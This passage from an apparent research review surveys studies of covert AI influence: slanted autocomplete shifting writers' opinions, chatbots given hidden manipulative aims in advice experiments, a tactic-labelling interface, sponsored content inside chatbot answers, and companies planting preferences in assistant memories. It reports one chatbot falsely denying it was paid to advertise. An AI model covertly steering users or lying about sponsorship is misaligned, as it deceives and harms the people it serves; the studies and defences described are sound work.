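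The team suspects that people partly persuade themselves of a view by writing it down. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because they find the mismatch uncomfortable. They may infer what they think from what they wrote, much as they would infer somebody else's opinion from an essay. Or the slanted ideas may be the ones most on their minds when they reach the survey. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

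The comparison doesn't quite isolate the act of writing, either. People read the list once, before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing and were tailored to the text in progress. In the preprint's abstract, the team attributed part of the influence to people putting slanted views into their own writing. The more cautious conclusion in the published abstract, that easier access to slanted information doesn't fully explain the effect, seems about right.

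In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its text, yet their opinions shifted too. That shift can't have come from accepting its sentences, though they may have picked up its ideas and put them in their own words.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found signs of this when they interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived while people were still working out what to say, so they stopped thinking about the question and started checking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong" and ended up writing about fake news and harassment.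 Others wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, but stayed on the assistant's topic.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times as high. The odds were still 65% higher when the analysis counted only the words people typed themselves. Some of this link probably arose because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the favourable one wrote about noticeably different topics from people with the critical one.

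So a writer can judge every suggestion honestly and still produce a one-sided essay. The assistant seldom offered points from the other side, which the writer might have agreed with just as readily.

### Few writers noticed

Three-quarters of the people who saw slanted suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Most also said the assistant had not influenced their thinking. The survey item combined two questions, so someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided had no good way to answer.

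In the 2023 study, 30% of writers noticed the assistant's slant when it disagreed with them, but only 10% did when it agreed. Writers it agreed with were somewhat more likely to think it had affected their argument (34% against about 20%), perhaps because they had accepted more of its text.

Naaman says in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One argued that the assistant had no influence, since they had turned some suggestions down.

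### How much this matters outside an experiment

These were short online tasks. In 2023, participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. The slant was also probably stronger than a company trying to avoid notice would use, since 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

Neither study measured how long the shift lasted. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that tried to persuade people about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an initial shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later. If autocomplete is similar, most of the effect of one session will fade, but people who use it every day would be repeatedly exposed to its influence.

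Repeated covert persuasion may have little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 0.36.

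Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the topic. When Velez and colleagues instead paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that covertly favoured it, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The initial shift is close to what Jakesch and colleagues found with autocomplete on the same subject.

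Hidden influence seems able to work moderately well once people are on the topic, but ordinary use seldom takes them there. Autocomplete has an advantage over a chatbot because it doesn't have to change the subject. Someone writing about fracking has already chosen the topic, though most people don't write about it often. The half-point shift is a reasonable guide to what might happen when someone writes about a political issue with a heavily slanted assistant, but a poor guide to how Gmail affects the average user.

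### Warnings before and explanations afterwards

In the second 2026 experiment, the team warned some people about the AI's slant before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Naaman summarised the message as "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Neither the warning nor the later disclosure reduced the shift in people's views.

Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the warning as one about misinformation, while Science News Explores compares it to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because checking facts doesn't help much against arguments that are accurate but one-sided.

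The later explanation did not undo the shift, so some people finished the study with opinions that the experiment had helped to give them. This is awkward for psychologists who rely on such explanations after misleading volunteers.

If hiding influence takes away people's defences, as the defence argument holds, a warning should restore some of them, but this one restored none that the team could measure. Perhaps the people who were warned considered the suggestions and found them convincing anyway, in which case they did have a chance to resist. But if good arguments explained most of the effect, the list of arguments should have been about as effective as the assistant.

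A general warning can reduce an AI's influence in conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people before they talked to a chatbot that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, such warnings cut the change in opinion by about half. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Those who got the strongest version of the message changed their opinions 28% less and argued back more.

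Autocomplete may be harder to argue with than a chatbot because its suggestions appear as the rest of the user's own sentence, not as a separate message the user can answer. This would explain why warnings worked with chatbots but not with autocomplete, although none of these studies tried the same warning in both settings.

The writing experiment may also have been too small to detect a partial benefit, since it split 1,097 people between at least four groups. In the smaller of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 1,216 people in three groups were barely enough to distinguish the warnings' effect from chance. So the result is good evidence that a general warning doesn't remove autocomplete's influence, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

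It also tested only one kind of notice. People already knew they were using an AI writing assistant, and the notice warned them that the assistant was slanted. According to Naaman's description, they weren't told who wanted the slant, why, or how suggestions can redirect a writer's thinking.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI seems to do very little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly everyone who saw an authorship label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far their opinions moved. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found much the same for a label on a chatbot, but disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade people did reduce its effect. More detailed labels don't always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*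 (2026), labels explaining how a flattering AI behaves changed what people thought of it but did not make them less susceptible to its advice.

The complaint against hidden influence still holds. If anything, it is stronger when people can't resist a slant even after a warning. A company that slants its writing assistant therefore can't assume that a one-line warning at the top of the page gives users a fair chance to resist.

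Williams-Ceci wonders whether the notice has to appear next to the slanted suggestion. Warnings during chatbot conversations have had some success. Changing the product might work better. Bhat and colleagues propose moving suggestions that could change a writer's topic or opinion into a sidebar, and offering several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. Naaman takes a simpler precaution and writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

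## Advisers with a hidden aim, and warnings shown as they speak

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to start investing, or what to do about an argument with a friend, may act on the answer the same day. Several teams have given a chatbot a secret aim and measured how this affected people who asked it for advice. One team also tested an interface that reveals the chatbot's aim and tactics during the conversation.

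### How far hidden aims change beliefs and choices

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 1,035 people in the US and UK each picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign hidden aim or no aim, and it either had a profile of the person or didn't. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky.

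Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to the neutral version. A more useful result is that a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Some of those beliefs were fairly innocent, though. One was that AI tools in education can help people learn, and coming to agree with that doesn't obviously harm anyone.

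Harm is easier to measure when people choose between options and one is plainly better than the others. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time after talking to a chatbot with a hidden aim, compared with 28.3% after a neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional dilemmas, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%.

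So a hidden aim added about 30 percentage points in both settings. It also made people less likely to switch to the best financial option, which they did 31.7% of the time with the neutral chatbot and only 5.3% of the time with the one that had a hidden aim.

Nobody in that experiment stood to lose money, but hidden aims also affect choices that people are paid to get right. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which always paid more after fees. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini raised the share who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. Corrupting the model's sources as well may do more damage. In *The Illusion of Choice*, hidden instructions combined with planted documents cut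 the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 points.

### Which tactics the models chose

In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the software drew three tactics at random before each of GPT-4o's replies, from a list that included flattery, guilt and false scarcity. GPT-4o could use only one of the three, or none.

Sabour and colleagues tested two chatbots with hidden aims, only one of which had a list of psychological tactics. The list made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. Someone who wants to steer users therefore doesn't need to know any psychology, because the model can work out how. The researchers counted tactics only for the chatbot with the list, which mostly chose pleasant ones. In the emotional dilemmas, 45.8% of its replies tried to make the person feel good about an option, and 5.1% used guilt.

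Google DeepMind's evaluation of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, shows more about what a model does when nobody suggests a tactic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. One version of the chatbot had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the covert goal but not the cues, and its instructions forbade it to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

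In the policy studies, a second AI model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given a goal but told not to deceive anyone. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other people or groups.

Using more of these cues didn't reliably make the chatbot more persuasive. On public policy, both versions did better than the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with smaller changes in people's views, and attacks on others correlated with larger ones. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number they tested.

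Results also varied by subject and country. The chatbot had its largest effects on investment choices, where it also got more people to stake part of a cash bonus on their decision. On health, the version with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, perhaps because the cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive. People in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons.

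The cards were one-sided too, so these studies measure what a conversation adds to a slanted set of arguments. Unlike Sabour and colleagues' experiment, they don't show how much worse off people were than they would have been with an honest adviser. The measures also count people who were persuaded by a good argument.

### People miss the friendly tactics

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven pairs of chatbot replies. Only one reply in each pair was manipulative, but the interviewers didn't tell participants this. In one scenario, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of lamps to buy.

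Interviewees readily noticed when a chatbot posed as an expert, pushed products or asked prying questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and padding, which resemble how chatbots normally write. Some noticed a tactic but didn't mind, because they found the reply comforting or convenient. The interviewees were few and all young, so the interviews show what kinds of tactic people overlook but not how often they do so. Seeing the two replies side by side probably made the tactics easier to spot than in ordinary use.

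Each participant in Sabour and colleagues' experiment talked to only one chatbot. Among those who discussed money with a chatbot that had a hidden aim but no list of tactics, 86.8% called it helpful and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted. When the chatbot also had the list, 28.9% did so. The tactics may have made the chatbot easier to detect without making it more effective.

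### Labels on each reply

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), again including Shen, built an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they appear. It shows no warning during the chatbot's first three replies. Then a notice appears in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and indicating whether its latest reply used emotional, cognitive or social pressure.

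After a short tutorial, the user continues chatting, and a small tag appears under every reply that uses a tactic. If the user clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the phrase and shows the tactic's name, a one-sentence explanation of how it may influence the reader, and the hidden aim it may serve. In the Birch answer, it might highlight "just £3,000 more", label it as framing, and add that the assistant is trying to sell the Birch.

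A running summary in the corner shows what share of the replies used tactics, which aims they served, and what a healthier assistant would have done. The user can open it at any time, and it appears in full at the end.

The team first tried a prototype on twelve volunteers, who read the tags but ignored a large panel of details beside the chat. The prototype's chatbot was so pushy that some volunteers learned nothing new from the tags, so the team made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

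In that experiment, 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for advice, and 238 of them saw the labels. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always had a harmful aim, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. Everyone had to send at least seven messages.

On a scale of 0 to 100, people's average agreement with the belief that the chatbot was promoting rose from about 37 to 53 without labels, and from about 35 to 39 with them. The labels therefore reduced the shift by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. The uncertainty range for the difference ran from about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is clearly real, though its exact size is less certain. People's confidence in their own rating rose by about 11 points in both groups, so those who saw labels didn't end up more doubtful.

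The team chose conditions in which beliefs would shift a lot. It used the eight statements on which beliefs had shifted most in the earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, and offered each person the topics on which they had the weakest views. The same chatbot would probably influence people with firmer opinions less, so there would be less influence for the labels to prevent.

A bigger worry is that some people may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, because they rated their belief again just after reading the full summary of how the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. The experiment also measured beliefs only once, straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the protection lasts.

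### How the interface knew

Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a short plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one aim, and the interface turned the plan into labels.

Smith and colleagues also tried to produce the labels from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently marked the tactics and aims in 100 replies. They agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against the researchers. The team gave up on that approach.

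A better model might make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't entirely solve the problem, because people disagree about which tactic a reply uses. Shen and colleagues had two trained readers name the tactic in 98 replies, and the readers agreed on just 55%. Finding the tactics may not identify the most dangerous replies either. When Shen and colleagues applied several existing detection methods to their conversations, the scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The only exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which was weakly related.

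So an outside tool couldn't have produced these labels by the method the team tried. The car site could disclose its aim without a detector, because it wrote the instruction containing that aim. Labelling each tactic is harder, because the model has to plan its replies and record the plan truthfully. A deployer that wants to hide its aim won't volunteer to disclose it or to label the tactics. This approach also wouldn't help with slants that nobody chose, such as the models' preference for Hyundai, because they don't appear in any plan.

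### Could labels make people distrust honest advice?

The labels made people think much less of the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5, compared with 5.0 among people without labels. They also rated it less ethical (2.8 against 4.6) and less reliable (3.2 against 4.8). Their willingness to act on its advice differed less (3.2 against 4.2), so some people recognised the manipulation and still planned to follow it.

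This distrust was justified, because the chatbot was working against them. The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the labels would help people tell good advice from bad or just make them suspicious of everything. Smith and colleagues could test this by putting the same labels on a neutral adviser's replies. If people rejected its good advice too, the labels would mainly be making them suspicious of the adviser, regardless of the quality of its advice.

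The labels may have made people slightly more suspicious of AI assistants in general. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone about the manipulation and then asked what they thought of AI assistants. Among people who had seen labels, belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2. It had barely changed among the others, even though they had also been told about the manipulation. The groups did not reliably differ on three other measures of trust in AI. The added suspicion seems small after one conversation, but it could grow if people saw labels every day.

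Too much suspicion would harm users. When Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the better fund, people who listened to it were more likely to choose well. A detector as poor as the one Smith and colleagues tried would also label many honest replies, and users might learn either to distrust good advice or to ignore the labels. The results support labels from someone who knows the chatbot's aim, but not yet labels from a browser add-on that has to guess it.

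### What people did once they could see the tactics

Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from people in the labelled group into 16 kinds of response. A message could count as more than one kind, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Type of response | The 16 strategies | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Going along | Replying normally; giving a short or passive reply | 40.5% |
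| Arguing with the advice | Questioning the logic; saying it didn't fit their situation or values; giving a counter-example; asking for evidence | 28.4% |
| Redirecting the chatbot | Asking for something more specific; refusing a suggestion; asking for the other side; vetoing a line of argument | 24.0% |
| Showing a feeling | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% |
| Challenging its motives | Pointing out a pattern of bias; asking whether it was manipulating them; ordering it to stop | 4.6% |

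People argued with the advice about six times as often as they challenged the chatbot's motives. One person wrote "could you stop pushing the paid apps", and another wrote only "Provide citations." The count includes messages people sent before the first label appeared, when they had no particular reason to object, so it doesn't establish that many people saw the warnings and did nothing. The team didn't sort the other group's messages, so we can't tell from the table whether the labels made people argue more.

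People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its aim. Those who argued, redirected it or showed some feeling tended to move less. Challenging its motives had no clear link with the direction people moved. These links don't show that arguing protects people, because someone who is hard to persuade will probably argue more anyway.

Smith and colleagues don't want the work of resisting to fall entirely on users. They warn that labels could become a "protective honeypot" by reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. They suggest that when a user objects, the system should drop the hidden aim or pass the conversation to a model without one. This partly answers Klenk's worry about leaving victims to protect themselves.

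### Why these warnings worked when others failed

The experiment compared the whole interface with no warning, so it shows that the interface reduced the shift in beliefs, at least immediately afterwards, but not which part caused the reduction. Any more detailed explanation is partly a guess. General warnings can also help, as Orchinik and Rand's did when given before a political chat, though the ones about slanted writing assistants had no measurable effect.

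Timing may matter, because the labels appeared while people were still making up their minds, whereas the writers were warned before they started or after they had finished. The end of the DISARM experiment offers some indirect support. Even after the researchers revealed the chatbot's tactics and exact aim, people who hadn't seen labels were more willing to act on its advice than people who had (3.6 against 2.8). But the labelled group had by then heard the message twice, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate the original belief again.

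Specific warnings may also help because people can act on them. A reader told only that an answer might be biased still has to find the bias, whereas a label marks the phrase. This fits Friestad and Wright's idea that recognising a tactic changes what a message means, but nobody has tested DISARM's highlights and explanations separately. Detail alone isn't enough, since detailed labels didn't protect people from a flattering AI in the earlier experiment on sycophancy.

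More direct evidence on telling people an adviser's aim is discouraging. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that their chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. The chatbot influenced investors just as much with that label as without it. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable benefit from also telling people which side the chatbot would take.

Perhaps knowing an adviser's aim helps only when the warning connects it to particular words. Whether it helps may also depend on the question, though both explanations are guesses. Investors who couldn't work out the fees had little to rely on except the chatbot, which was sometimes right, while someone discussing whether to work longer hours can fall back on their own experience.

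The interface also differed from the other warnings in ways unrelated to how informative it was. It interrupted the conversation, required a tutorial, repeated its warnings and used the word "manipulative", which is much harsher than "sponsored" or "may be biased". Any of these differences could have made people more wary. An experiment could separate their effects by giving some people only the interruption, some only the adviser's aim, and some the full labels.

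Under the consent argument, the aim is the most important thing to disclose, and these results don't undermine that. The investors could at least decide whether they wanted advice from a bank that profited from their choice. But knowing about the bank's interest didn't help them resist its chatbot, so a disclosure may be enough for consent without giving people an adequate defence against the influence.

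## Advertising inside chatbot answers

Advertising gives companies an ordinary commercial reason to steer an assistant. A deployer can sell advertising space beside an answer, or it can sell influence over the answer itself. OpenAI sells space beside ChatGPT's answers and promises that advertisers won't influence the answers. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies to find out what would happen if a company allowed that influence.

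### A chatbot that recommended what it was told to

Tang, Sun and colleagues recruited 179 people in the US on the pretext of having them judge a chatbot's personality. The study appears in *Ads That Talk Back*, a journal paper that grew out of their preprint *GenAI Advertising* (2024). Participants used the chatbot for three set tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then for a task of their own and a few minutes of free use. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. With each model, some people saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads and some saw labelled ads, which made six groups of about 30.

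The software sorted each request into one of 576 topics and picked a product at random from ten listed under that topic, as a stand-in for an auction between advertisers. It also inferred the user's age, job, interests and personality from the conversation. The system prompt then instructed the model to mention the product subtly and favourably when it was relevant, add a link, and tailor the pitch to the user. When someone asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, the chatbot would suggest a particular calorie-tracking app.

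Some ads appeared in unexpected places, such as one participant's cover letter, which came back with a sentence about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. Any employer who received that letter would have read an unlabelled advertisement in the applicant's own voice.

The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation. In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised these were ads. One person who saw Coursera and LinkedIn assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. This was a reasonable guess, since models favour well-known brands even without payment.

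People rated the GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads as more helpful and credible than any other, including the same model without ads. Some mistook its links to advertisers for references. Its users also responded 19.1% more positively to the products it advertised than any other group did. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson".

The evidence that the ads changed anyone's choices is weaker. Nobody bought anything, so the researchers relied on self-reports. Twenty-one participants said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, but this count includes people who saw no ads, and some of the suggestions were things like baking tips. In the tests Tang and colleagues reported in the preprint, the six groups didn't differ reliably in what they wrote about trusting the chatbot, being influenced by it or changing their minds. The groups did differ in how they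 felt about the products, but part of that difference may be only because two of the groups saw no ads.

Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that the ads influenced people's product choices. That seems a little strong for the Michigan experiment, which is more useful for what it shows about whether people notice ads. The ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues is better evidence that a chatbot can sell things, because it recorded what people actually picked.

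### Half the people missed the label

The label was a blue link reading "Sponsored" at the bottom right of every reply that contained an ad. The team modelled it on the labels in Google's search results. Users who clicked on it could see the profile the chatbot had built of them and which products it had advertised.

Tang and colleagues found that only 51.7% of the people who had the label noticed it, and only two clicked. The label seemed to make people like the chatbot less. Those who had it rated the GPT-4o chatbot lower on every measure than people who saw the same kind of ads unlabelled, but the groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Some participants said they felt angry or tricked when they found out.

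Far more people, about 18, raised the ads with the chatbot itself, either asking about them or telling it to stop, with messages such as "remove the portion about nike, please." GPT-4o tended to drop the ads when users got frustrated, while GPT-3.5 had difficulty doing so. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Asking the assistant is a natural way to find out about a sponsor, but it works only if the deployer ensures that the assistant has the information and answers truthfully.

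Tang and colleagues suggest letting people control ads from within the chat and highlighting the parts of a reply that a sponsor influenced. The DISARM interface similarly marked manipulative phrases, but a sponsor's influence should be easier to mark because the deployer knows who paid.

The experiment may overstate how often people would notice ads in a commercial product, because its chatbot advertised at every opportunity. A company whose chatbot did so once a week would be much harder to catch. However, the participants had no reason to expect ads in a chatbot, and many people have since got used to them.

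### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, says that testing began in the US on 9 February 2026, later than the January date that Maier and colleagues give. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service by 21 October, and it covered 89 countries. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only those on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan may see ads, and OpenAI doesn't show them to accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

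The ads are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI has also begun showing picture ads while ChatGPT generates an image, a format it introduced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, and doesn't accept political advertising. It promises that ads don't influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT tells people. ChatGPT doesn't have access to the ad under its own answer unless the user chooses to share it and ask about it.

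Advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks, and any messages that a user chooses to send them, but not the user's chats. The advertising system, however, makes heavy use of the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that works out what a person wants over several turns of a chat. If personalisation is on, the system can also draw on past chats, stored memories and the ads that the person has clicked or hidden. Otherwise it relies mainly on the current chat. OpenAI launched without personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

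Advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers, but when personalisation is on, ChatGPT's replies are among the signals used to choose which ads appear. If ChatGPT told the family that a large boot matters with small children, an ad for the Birch might appear directly underneath and look like the next step in the advice. The answer would still be honest, but it would make the ad seem more credible.

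A newer product may make the separation even harder to maintain. In September, OpenAI began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. If a sponsored agent can hold a conversation, the ad itself is talking to the user, and a label would have to make clear throughout whom the agent speaks for.

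Tang and Shin report that Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023, and that Google has since experimented with them. Meta instead uses people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. This keeps the conversation free of ads, but someone who asks Meta's assistant about baby names may not connect the question with the pram ads in their feed.

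Anthropic has promised to carry no ads. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt response* (2026) describes the company's commercial, which announces that ads are coming to AI, "But not to Claude." In the same article, Iyer, who teaches advertising at the university, called ads in AI tools "inevitable". Building these models costs a great deal, so Anthropic's promise depends partly on whether it can find enough money elsewhere.

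### The rule that people must be able to recognise an ad

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, has been dealing with disguised ads for decades. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) begins its history of the problem in 1967, with a newspaper column about local restaurants. The column described how chefs prepared the meals and gave the prices. It read like independent journalism, but it was advertising. The FTC suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" close by in clear type, but warned that some ads copy an article so exactly that the caption becomes "meaningless and incapable of curing the deception".

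Later cases involved a bookseller who mailed fake magazine reviews with a torn edge and a friendly handwritten note, and a sunglasses company that paid for a television "investigation" of its own brand. The FTC objected to the disguise, whether or not the products were any good. An ad's format is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about who is behind the ad in a way that affects what they do, even when every claim about the product is true. The Birch answer could therefore be deceptive even though all eight of its figures are correct.

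A label has to be prominent, use simple words and appear with the ad. Telling people after they have clicked is too late. The test is whether reasonable consumers recognise the ad as advertising, and a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of them. The "Sponsored" link in the Michigan experiment would probably fail that test, since nearly half the people shown it did not notice it. ChatGPT's ads come much closer to what the FTC asks for. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that researchers found the early ads recognisable as advertising and distinct from the answers, though they expect the format to change.

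The FTC's position on search engines is the most relevant to chatbots. People ordinarily expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so it must disclose when someone has paid to have a result included or moved up. The rule already covers which results people see and in what order, as well as the wording of ads. If the Birch's maker paid a general-purpose assistant to put its car first, then by the same reasoning the assistant's deployer would have to tell the family.

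The rule's requirements are less clear for a car site that promotes the Birch only because it earns more on each one. Most of the FTC's examples involve a message falsely presented as coming from an independent source, and shoppers expect a shop to promote its own stock. The site's conduct would be harder to defend if it presented its assistant as an impartial adviser.

### When the promotion is in the choice of facts

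A label works well on a box under the answer because the reader can see which words the advertiser paid for. Suppose the car site instead puts "Sponsored" beside the Birch's name within the answer. The family knows that somebody has paid to promote the Birch, and may discount the claim that it is well worth a look. But the warning about the Alder's boot has no label, and the ebook experiment suggested that such caveats may persuade buyers more than praise does.

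Omissions are even harder to label. In other tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT 5.1 disrupted purchases by bringing up sponsored options 94% of the time. A label could deal with that, since the user can see the interruption. But Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in comparisons unfavourable to the sponsor 24% of the time, and a label can't be attached to a price that the answer leaves out.

The site could label the whole answer with a line saying it has asked its assistant to favour the Birch. This is more honest because it covers everything the instruction may have affected, including the parts about the Alder, and it tells the family the site's aim. But they would still have to work out what a neutral answer would have looked like, and telling investors about a bank's interest didn't weaken the influence of the bank's chatbot.

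Giving people something to compare the sales pitch with would probably help more than a better label. The site could show a plain table of prices, mileage, boot size and warranty above the pitch, or offer the answer its assistant would have given without the instruction to promote. Either would show what the pitch had left out or played down. Either would also make the promotion less effective, so a company is unlikely to do it voluntarily.

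Software might catch some of the ads that companies don't disclose. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the exact location of an ad in a chatbot's reply. Their best detectors were very effective. When the style of advertising changed, these mostly kept working, but the lightweight ones that could run on an ordinary user's device did not. It isn't obvious what even a good detector of this kind would mark in the car answer, since both versions name both cars and give the same facts.

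The simplest solution is to keep payment out of the answer, as OpenAI says it does. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, calls that assurance "a marketing pitch, not an obligation", and points out that influence can enter through ranking, framing and omission without looking like an ad. CIPPIC may understate the promise's legal force, because a company that tells the public its answers are independent when they aren't is probably misleading its customers, and regulators can act on that. CIPPIC also argues that a company that depends on advertising will start to design its product around advertising, even if no advertiser ever touches an answer. It could, for example, train its model to steer chats towards shopping and still keep a promise that advertisers can't alter what ChatGPT tells people.

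### Preferences planted by outsiders

All of this assumes the deployer knows about the promotion. Microsoft has reported that outside companies have tried to plant preferences in AI assistants' memories, so that the assistants will favour those companies in later conversations. The deployer earns nothing from this and can't label the promotion, because it doesn't know that the preference came from a company rather than the user.

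The planted preference is also hard for the user to notice. Someone who asks about cars in June has no reason to connect the answer with something their assistant stored in March. And a stored preference for a brand looks normal, because people want an assistant to remember what they like.

In the closest of the FTC's older cases, employees of a public relations firm posed as ordinary customers to review a client's games in Apple's app store, and the FTC held the firm responsible. By the same reasoning, a company that planted a preference in an assistant would be to blame for it. Deployers can still help by checking what enters an assistant's memory, and users who can read their stored notes would benefit from looking through them occasionally.

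### The case for advertising

Companies need a way to pay for free chatbots, and some use advertising. OpenAI's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) argues that this helps keep a free version available to more than a billion people. Many of them couldn't afford a subscription or wouldn't think it worth the price. Smaller companies face the same problem. AdExchanger's *One chatbot's journey to introducing ads that don't suck* describes how the company behind Luzia, an assistant used mainly in Latin America, struggled to make money from Google's ad network and turned to one designed for chatbots.

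People have long accepted this bargain in newspapers, television and search engines. The FTC's policy doesn't treat advertising itself as a problem, and most readers have no trouble with a page that has articles on one side and ads on the other.

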